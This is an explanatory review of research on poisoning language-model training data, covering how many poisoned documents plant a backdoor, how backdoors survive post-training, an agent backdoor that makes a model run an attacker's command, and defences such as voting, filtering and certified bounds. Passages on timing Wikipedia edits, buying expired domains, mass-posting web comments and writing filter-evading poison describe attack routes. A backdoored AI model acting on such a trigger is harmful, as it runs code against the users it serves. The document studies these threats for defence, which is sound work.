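The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is the best available test of the theory. The model, the trigger and the learning rate stayed the same while the number of clean English questions, which correspond to the clean cloud in the theory, grew about a hundredfold. Under the theory, the attacker should have needed either 100 times as many poisoned examples or, with learned features, a trigger 3.2 times as strong. The number needed hardly changed. In pretraining, the theory might still hold if larger models represent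 the trigger more distinctly, which would act like an increase in α as the corpus grew. That explanation does not apply to GPT-3.5-turbo, because the model did not change.

The theory also describes a classifier fitted to unlimited data, so it includes the fraction of examples that are poisoned but not their number. It therefore cannot explain why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite data to future work. The smallest poisoned fraction in their experiments is 1%, about 6,000 times the share of tokens that the 250 documents made up in the largest pretraining corpus.

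Assuming unlimited data can change the exponent that relates damage to the poisoned fraction. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* shows this for damage to clean performance in a regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one setting of how extreme the data are, the damage grows as the poisoned fraction to the power 0.6 if the number of dimensions grows along with the data, and to the power 1.33 if the data become unlimited first. Cutting the fraction a hundredfold reduces the damage about 16-fold in the first case and about 460-fold in the second. A language model has billions of parameters and not vastly more training tokens, so it is hard to justify assuming that the unlimited-data result applies.

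### When a stronger trigger backfires

In the single-neuron theory, the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time, and a stronger trigger always helps. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) let the two strengths differ in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. For example, an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign is limited in how large they can make it, but can make the mark on the training images as strong as they like.

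They studied linear classifiers with about as many dimensions as examples, and held the test trigger and the poisoned fraction fixed while they strengthened the training trigger. Attack success rose to a peak and then fell. When training minimises squared error, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

*h* = *A*α / (*B* + *C*α²),

where *A*, *B* and *C* do not depend on α. For a weak training trigger *h* grows with α, and for a strong one it shrinks as 1/α.

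Suppose a poisoned example needs two extra points of score to get the attacker's label. If its trigger has strength 1, the classifier must learn a weight of 2, but if the strength is 20, a weight of 0.1 is enough. A test trigger of strength 0.5 then adds one point in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that the classifier learns very little from them. Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained it to separate two kinds of picture, with 5% of the data poisoned and a 2 × 2 pixel patch as the trigger.

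The result is consistent with the single-neuron theory. When the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its effect on the score is α*h*, which rises steadily toward a limit. The result also doesn't affect an attacker who types the same string that appeared in the training documents. But when the test trigger is restricted, it limits how much a stronger training trigger can help. For small poisoned fractions, *A* and *C* are proportional to the fraction, so the largest possible *h* is proportional to the square root of the fraction. This theory therefore predicts dilution too. With 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, even the best training trigger leaves the classifier with a weight 4.5 times smaller.

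Both theories also imply that a trigger works best in a direction where the clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues prove this for squared error. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, that a direction of large variance makes the attack easier, but in their formula the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation along the trigger. The advantage of low-variance directions agrees with the previous section's account, in which clean data do little to counteract a pattern they hardly contain.

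### Holding on to rare examples

None of these theories includes forgetting, which ruined the attack when the poison came at the start of fine-tuning. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents are on average 48 million tokens apart in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and about a billion apart in one of 260 billion. If a model forgot a fixed fraction of what it had learned with every token, an attacker would need more poisoned documents in the larger corpus.

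Some parameters change little between appearances of the trigger. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding, and *TIDE* (2026) derives a limit on how much training can push the embedding of a rare token. If the token makes up a share *f* of the text, and training takes τ steps on batches of *B* sequences of *T* tokens, the expected sum of the squared gradients is at most

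τ × *f* × *B* × *T* × *G*²,

where *G* is the largest gradient a step can produce. The product τ*fBT* is simply the number of times the token appears. A trigger token that appears 250 times therefore has the same limit in any corpus. But this covers only the embedding, while the rest of the network changes at every step. A trigger that the tokenizer splits into common pieces has no embedding of its own to protect.

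Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied forgetting in the network as a whole. They added an invented task, such as comparing two symbols according to a hidden order, to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. When the task was rare, only the larger models learned it. In another test, they kept the task's overall frequency the same but delivered it in bursts, for example 100 instances every 100 batches instead of one per batch. Models learned the task less well when the gaps between bursts were longer.

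The proposed explanation is interference. Ordinary text keeps changing a small model's parameters, including those just adjusted for the rare task, so the model starts almost from scratch at the next burst of examples. A large model has already learned most of the common patterns and has spare parameters, so its updates on ordinary text are weak and mostly preserve what it learned about the rare task. At the parameters that mattered most for the task, the gradient from ordinary text overlapped noticeably with the task's own gradient in a 20-million-parameter model, but hardly at all in a billion-parameter model.

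This could help to explain why the required count stays flat when model and corpus grow together. In a simplified version of the theory, Huang and colleagues prove that a model with room for *N* features keeps the *N* most useful ones, where usefulness is a feature's frequency multiplied by its size. If a backdoor's frequency falls 20-fold, the larger model keeps it only if the minimum usefulness for a feature to be kept is also 20 times lower. In the mixture of tasks they simulated, this threshold falls roughly as 1/*N*². A language model's parameter count grows roughly as the square of its width, so if *N* scales with width, a model with 20 times the parameters would have a threshold about 20 times lower, just low enough to keep the backdoor. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 1/*N*² comes from the feature sizes that Huang and colleagues chose, but it shows how a rule about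 frequency could produce a constant count.

For a model of fixed size, however, the same rule predicts a count proportional to the corpus. The pretraining runs on half and double the usual amount of text contradict this prediction for the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models. The rule describes where training would eventually settle, but a pretraining run usually goes through its text about once and may stop long before the model loses a rare feature. The tasks that Huang and colleagues planted were also much more common than a typical backdoor. The rarest appeared about once every ten batches, or some 5,000 times in a 50,000-step run, 20 times the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

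## Does the result hold for harder behaviours and fully trained models?

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and they measured those planted during pretraining before any post-training, which might have erased them. They leave open how post-training affects the backdoors and whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. In their ethics statement, they say they demonstrated no successful end-to-end attack, because none of their attacks had survived realistic post-training.

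### Clean training and corrective examples

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B at step 142,000, close to the end of its pretraining, and trained it on five fully poisoned batches, or about 5,100 examples. They then finished the run with about 1,000 steps on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In a longer test, three backdoors that started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how densely the poison had been packed into the batches, but three cases were too few for the researchers to find a rule.

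Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. In these experiments an answer in German stood in for a harmful answer, so Souly and colleagues simulated safety training with German questions and English answers. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, backdoored with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

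A developer could therefore undo much of the attack with about as many examples as the attacker had used to plant it. But this developer knew which behaviour to correct. The corrective examples did not contain the trigger, and each one rewarded the opposite of what the backdoor did. Ordinary safety training consists of such examples for harmful requests, so a developer can write those without knowing about any backdoor, but would have no reason to write examples against switching to German without suspecting that behaviour. The correction was also blunt, since a model that answers German questions in English is of little use to German speakers.

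Clean training can also disable a backdoor without opposing it so directly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% after poisoning 2% of the examples of good answers. Preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers then removed the effect. Afterwards, a separate model that rates answers gave overlapping scores to answers produced with and without the trigger.

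Other backdoors survived safety training in the sleeper-agents experiments. Souly and colleagues point out that those experiments used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, and so may be closer to real practice than their own simulation.

### A backdoor in an agent that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more serious behaviour after a full course of post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used entirely clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by running commands in a terminal. The clean data consisted of about 144,000 examples of good answers, 9,369 preference pairs, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results.

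When the trigger is present, the backdoored agent is meant to issue a fixed command that lets the attacker run code on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tried a rare trigger string, which the attacker has to get into something the agent reads, and an ordinary one that can turn up in a user's own request. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or around 500,000 documents at the average length of about 200 tokens implied by Hu and colleagues' figures.

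They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the command. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The attack success rates in most other studies are closer to a single-attempt rate, so the table gives both the single-attempt and 32-attempt rates. Each figure is the average of three training runs, measured after all post-training.

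| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary string, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string worked on a small minority of prompts. In 32 attempts per prompt, it succeeded at least once on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would be about 44%.

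Clean post-training did little to remove either backdoor once the model had learned the agent's format. At 4 billion parameters, the ordinary string worked on 92.0% of prompts after training on examples of good answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare string worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean preference training was enough to remove the backdoor. This may be because the preference pairs in the agent study were about safe conversation and did not discourage the command, whereas the German questions with English answers opposed the backdoor directly.

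The attack's success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. They tried two styles. At 4 billion parameters, with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the success rate for the ordinary string was 92.7% with the more effective style and 3.2% with the other. Neither style noticeably damaged the model. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and no agent issued the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests without the trigger.

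### Ten times as many documents

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoned fraction for the rare string at 4 billion parameters, with one training run at each level. The run at 0.1%, the best of the three behind the 10.5% average, succeeded on 20.0% of the 1,000 test prompts. The success rate was 0.8% (8 prompts) at 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, and 1.4% (14 prompts) at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the lower fraction to chance. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but very weak.

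In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish attack to work at every model size. The agent attack used ten times as many documents and had little effect. Its documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, but the 2,500 of them still held about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents.

The two studies differ in both the behaviour and the post-training, so comparing them can't separate their effects. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues is a closer comparison because it also went through clean post-training. In a corpus of the same size, it still had a clear effect with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, while the agent backdoor worked on 0.8% of prompts with 0.01% poisoned. The models and documents differed too, but this suggests that the behaviour accounts for much of the gap. Almost any nonsense counts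 as gibberish, but to run the attacker's command the model has to produce an exact string in the right format instead of what the user asked for. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent backdoor likewise needed far more poisoned examples than the German one in GPT-3.5-turbo.

Post-training may still have erased part of the backdoor. Before post-training, the model has not learned the format in which the agent receives requests, so testing it then does not settle the question. With the rare string at 0.1%, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model worked on 0.4% of prompts before post-training and 13.1% after its first stage. The second rate might have been higher if that stage had taught the format without also teaching good behaviour.

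The agent's task is also still simple in that the command is always the same. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the machine, or a coding agent that inserts a different hidden flaw into each program, so they leave open whether an attacker could plant such behaviours as durably.

### Count or fraction in the agent runs?

The main agent runs all used the same amount of text, but in an appendix Hu and colleagues report ten further runs with the corpus scaled to model size, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest model to 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest. The table combines these with the two low-dose runs already described and shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the post-training. A dash means they report no run.

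| Poisoned documents | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned fraction (tokens) | Rare string | Ordinary string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 0.00005% | – | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 0.001% | – | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% | – |
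| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% | – |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% | – |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | – |

Although 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, they did not produce this behaviour in any of the five runs, at any of the three sizes.

The rows with 50,000 documents should be the most informative, since the count is fixed while the fraction falls nearly sevenfold. The three rates should be similar if only the count matters, and should fall as the models and corpora grow if only the fraction matters. They go from 0.6% to 20.8% and then to 0.8%, which matches neither prediction.

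Every row is a single run, so chance could explain this pattern. At a poisoned fraction of 0.1%, three runs that differed only in the random seed ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% for the rare string at 1.7 billion parameters, and from 3.8% to 20.0% at 4 billion. The 20.8% result is also higher than all three 1.7-billion-parameter results, even though those runs had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoned fraction. Differences between seeds are therefore as large as the effects the table would need to show.

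The ordinary string would make a better test. At 1.7 billion parameters, its success rate rose from zero with 2,500 documents to 51.9% with about 500,000, so the number needed lies somewhere in between. Finding that number at each model size would take several runs at several doses. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 16 processors four and a half days, which explains why Hu and colleagues ran each setting once.

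### Do larger models need fewer examples?

The number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining may stay flat partly because larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples. The main agent runs isolate the effect of model size, because all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. Success rose with size for both triggers. For the ordinary string, the worst run at 4 billion parameters (87.9%) did better than the best at 1.7 billion (83.5%). For the rare string the runs overlapped, so the trend is less certain. Hu and colleagues write that success rose with size in every configuration, but with the less effective style of document, success for the rare string stayed at about zero at every size.

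These runs show that a larger model learns more from the same poison, but they do not measure how much less poison it needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* comes closer. Its experiments trained adapters on 546 clean examples to classify prompts as harmless or as attacks on a chatbot, and added poisoned examples to make the classifier label any attack containing the trigger as harmless. With 15 poisoned examples, the average success rate over three seeds was 31% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model reached 92% with 23 examples. The larger one averaged 85% with 10, and the experiments tried no count between 10 and 15, so it needed at most 15 to match the smaller model's 92%.

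These thresholds depend on the set-up. Each run went through its small dataset more than five times, so 23 examples meant roughly 130 exposures, whereas pretraining usually uses each document about once. On the smaller model, changing the trigger lowered the success rate with 25 examples from 100% to 79%, and halving the adapter size lowered it to 53%. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 25 examples produced success rates from under 30% to over 90%, depending on the seed. The number of clean examples never changed, so the experiments did not test whether more clean data would dilute the poison.

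Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found evidence against an effect of model size. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and their backdoor took hold at about 50 poisoned examples in both models. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to. Tan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and give only an approximate threshold, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as that between 23 and 15.

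Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the adapter threshold by at least a third. If the same trend held from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest model would need less than half as many poisoned documents as the smallest, given the same corpus. Souly and colleagues could then have found a flat count because this drop offset a slightly more than twofold rise caused by nearly 22 times as much clean text. That rise would still be far smaller than the growth in the corpus. This is only a rough illustration, because fine-tuning a small classifier is a poor guide to pretraining.

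Nobody has published a test of this at the size of the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, since the attack's success showed no sign of levelling off by 4 billion parameters. They also note that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data late in pretraining, with unknown effects on backdoors.

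## Should a defence assume a fraction or a count?

Developers can't wait for a poisoning experiment at commercial scale before deciding how much poisoned data to prepare for. A guarantee against poisoning limits the harm an attacker can do if the attacker controls no more than a stated amount of data. Researchers have proved guarantees that state this amount as a fraction and others that state it as a count.

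### A bound for a given fraction

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a developer who discards outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and adds ε*n* points to *n* clean ones, so ε = 30% means that 23% of the combined data is poisoned.

The bound concerns the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. For any attack of this size, the classifier's average loss on fresh clean data is at most approximately

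(average loss on the clean training data) + ε × (largest loss on any point that passes the outlier check),

calculated for whichever model makes this sum smallest. Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no point that gets past the check can cost it more than 2. With ε = 3%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. For the loss that Steinhardt and colleagues used, the error rate is never higher than the average loss, so at most 11% of answers would be wrong. If the clean data grew a hundredfold and the attacker added no more points, the bound would fall to 0.0506.

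The damage a given fraction of poisoned data can do depends on the dataset. When the outlier check used the true centre of each class, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% on two sets of images, even with ε = 30%. On film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to pass the check. A real developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may already be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, an attack with ε = 30% shifted the estimated centres and raised the error on one image set to 40%.

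The bound does not cover neural networks, because it requires a convex loss, one with no false minima where training could get stuck. It also limits only the average loss on clean data, and a backdoor could leave that loss almost unchanged. A developer worried about backdoors needs a guarantee for individual inputs.

### A vote that tolerates a given count

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence with such a guarantee. Like the voting learner of Gao and colleagues, the defence trains a separate model on each part of the data. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi summed the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who adds an example therefore cannot move any other example to a different part, and changes at most one vote.

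Suppose 15 models classify a road sign. Eleven vote "stop", three vote "speed limit" and one votes "yield". Each model that the attacker corrupts can move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of eight by two. After three corrupted models the vote is 8 to 6, and after four it is 7 to 7. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any three added or deleted examples, or four if the developer has decided in advance that "stop" wins ties. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one model's training data and may add the new version to another's.

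*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

The vote can withstand at most half as many changes as there are models, and it reaches that limit only if all the models agree. Splitting the training data into more parts therefore allows a larger guarantee, but each model then sees less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and German traffic signs show this trade-off. The last column gives the number of added or deleted examples at which the vote was still provably right on half the test images.

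| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

For the photographs and the traffic signs, using more parts lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

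### The lethal dose

A training set ten times as large can be split into ten times as many parts of the same size. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 examples gives the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. With 100,000 examples there are 100 models, which vote about 80 to 20, and about 30 votes must change to produce a tie. With a million examples, about 300 must change. The guarantee is still stated as a count, but that count grows in proportion to the training set.

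Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that any defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones, where *n* is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to answer a given input correctly.

Pure memorisation is one of the proven cases. If 10,000 equally common inputs have labels that follow no pattern, a learner has to see an input to know its label, so it needs on the order of 10,000 examples. In a training set of a million, each input appears about 100 times. An attacker can make the label of any one input impossible to recover by relabelling its 100 or so copies. This number is *N*/*n*, the size of the training set divided by the number of examples the learner needs. In a training set of 100 million, the attacker would have to relabel about 10,000 copies.

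The argument about the two spam filters that disagreed over invoices can be made more general. Suppose two sources of data call for different answers to some input, but differ in a share δ of the examples they produce. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker who can alter a share δ of the training set can make data from one source look like data from the other. The number of clean examples a learner needs is therefore inversely related to the share an attacker must alter.

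Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for two other kinds of classification problem, but not in general. Their attacker knows the clean distribution and can delete examples as well as add them. An attacker who can only publish new web pages is weaker, so a defence might tolerate more than *N*/*n* documents from them.

If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence, and improving it means finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the individual models on more heavily altered copies of their images, which helps a model learn from few examples. The guarantee doubled for the photographs and tripled for the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

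The near-constant count in language models is consistent with the conjecture, because Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training and the conjecture concerns the best available defence. If a corpus grew 20-fold and were split into parts of the same size as before, a vote among models trained on each part could tolerate about 20 times as many poisoned documents. A developer can therefore assume that a fixed fraction of poison is tolerable only after adopting a defence that makes it so. Without such a defence, a larger corpus is not known to give any protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

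### What voting would cost a language model

To guarantee that 250 added documents can't change an answer, a developer would need at least 500 models, all in agreement. Splitting the 260-billion-token corpus 500 ways gives each model 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the largest model in the experiments. The computing bill would be modest, but 500 tiny models voting on each next word would be a poor substitute for one large model, because none is trained on enough text to learn much.

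Models that predict text also rarely all agree, since many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. If 60% of the models chose one word and 20% chose another, the developer would need 1,250 models to withstand 250 poisoned documents, and each model could have only about 10 million parameters.

Giving each of the 500 models a full-sized corpus would take 130 trillion tokens, while the open corpus described in *Dolma* (2024) contains three trillion. Training and answering each query would also take 500 times the computing power.

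Voting looks more practical for fine-tuning, where every model can start from the same pretrained one and needs few examples. Levine and Feizi tried something similar with the photographs, letting all the models share features learned from the whole set of unlabeled images and dividing only the labels among them. With 1,000 parts, the vote was still 89% accurate, and half the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. This assumes that the images are trustworthy, which for a language model would mean assuming that nobody poisoned the pretraining.

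### What a filter has to achieve

Developers more commonly protect a corpus by filtering it, and how good the filter must be depends on whether they assume a fraction or a count. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor, but 100 were not. If an attacker plants *m* documents, a filter must remove at least a fraction 1 − 100/*m* of them to leave no more than 100.

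| Documents planted | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

If the attack needed 0.1% of the tokens instead, an attacker would have to place about 155,000 of these documents in the largest corpus. None of the attackers in the table could do that, so the developer would not need a filter against them. A developer who assumes a fraction will also worry less as the corpus grows. Under a count, whether the attack works depends only on how many documents the attacker plants.

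A filter's effect is easier to judge by how much it multiplies the attacker's work. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 25,000 to keep 250. This helps a great deal against someone who writes each document by hand or needs an account for each one, but much less against someone who posts with a program.

False alarms do less harm by comparison. A filter that wrongly discards one in a thousand of the roughly 260 million clean documents in the largest corpus loses 260,000, which would hardly affect the model. But nobody could read that many discarded documents to find the 250 poisoned ones, so the developer might never learn that an attack had taken place.

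If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, even discarding documents at random would help. Training on a random 40% of the corpus would leave about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents. This would do nothing against an attack that needs a fixed fraction, because the attacker's share would stay the same. It would also mean a smaller or undertrained model, so a developer would try it only if other filters had failed.

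These calculations assume that the filter catches each document independently and with the same probability. In practice, all of an attacker's documents may share a feature that the filter detects, or none may have it. A filter that looks for long runs of random characters could catch all the gibberish documents. It would miss the more effective poison of Hu and colleagues, which was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note on a routine software change that mentioned the attacker's command. They chose this style partly because it leaves a defender no fixed format to search for.

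### How much attackers can place

The number of poisoned documents that reach a filter depends on how attackers get their data into the corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways of doing this. The first exploits datasets that consist of links. When a linked site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and decide what later downloaders receive. The researchers bought some of these domains and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

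Carlini and colleagues also simulated the attack on LAION-400M. The attacker could replace the images but not the captions, so they picked images whose captions already named the object they wanted the model to predict. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. For $60, an attacker could buy control of about 40,000 images, 40 times as many as this attack used, though their captions would not necessarily be suitable.

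The second way uses Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo malicious changes within minutes, but training sets contain snapshots of Wikipedia, and the program that takes them goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes, so an attacker could edit it just beforehand. From records of past edits, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. They expect limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a real attacker well below that.

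The 0.27% share of Dolma quoted in the first section also depends on a figure from Zhang and colleagues, who put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model trained on Dolma. That figure looks far too high, because 4.3% of a three-trillion-token corpus is 129 billion tokens, and English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, or about seven billion tokens. Unless the developers repeated it many times, Wikipedia would make up about 0.2% of the corpus and the attacker's part of Wikipedia about 0.015% of the corpus, or 450 million tokens.

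The text an attacker could poison through Wikipedia is about a seventh of the 0.1% of training data that Zhang and colleagues let their attacker control, so a developer who assumed an attack needs 0.1% would conclude that Wikipedia alone is not enough. But it is about a thousand times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day so that moderators' corrections can reach it, which they estimate would cut the surviving vandalism fivefold. That delay would add a comfortable margin if an attack needed 0.1% of the data, but if it needs only 250 documents, the attacker would still have about 200 times as much text as they need.

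Some defences don't assume any particular amount of poisoned data. If a dataset of links comes with a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, a downloader can reject any image that has changed. However, this also rejects many images whose changes are harmless. When Carlini and colleagues checked an older dataset, 2.9 million of its images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

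### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines poisoning through comments posted on public web pages, which requires neither money nor good timing. It estimates how likely a comment is to reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities.

- **The page takes comments.** They found a comment section on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most pretraining text.
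- **The comment survives text extraction.** The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments.
- **The page survives filtering.** About 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality used to build Dolma 3, a recent successor to Dolma.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need to visit about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comment sections, and the attacker could skip the rest. The ordinary pipeline already removes 96% of comments, although it was not designed to catch poison, but a program that posts 6,300 comments would still get about 250 into the corpus.

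The true number is probably higher. Graf and colleagues ran the test on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, and counted every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, though some sites require an account and moderators delete comments. The figure of 250 also comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while these comments averaged 37.5 words. It is untested whether 250 pages with so little poison on each would plant a backdoor.

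The kind of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and similar unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of false or biased claims kept their meaning.

For such claims, a fraction may be the better assumption. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, including comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They held the poisoned fraction fixed, so the largest model saw 20 times as many of these comments as the smallest. The bias after pretraining was about the same at every size, particularly at the higher fractions. If the bias depended on the count, the larger models should have been more biased, unless the effect had already reached its limit. Further training on clean data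 removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

A larger corpus does help protect against this kind of propaganda. At about 50 tokens a comment, an attacker would need two million surviving comments, or roughly 50 million posted ones, to make up 0.01% of a trillion-token corpus. A backdoor with a rare trigger might need only the 6,300.
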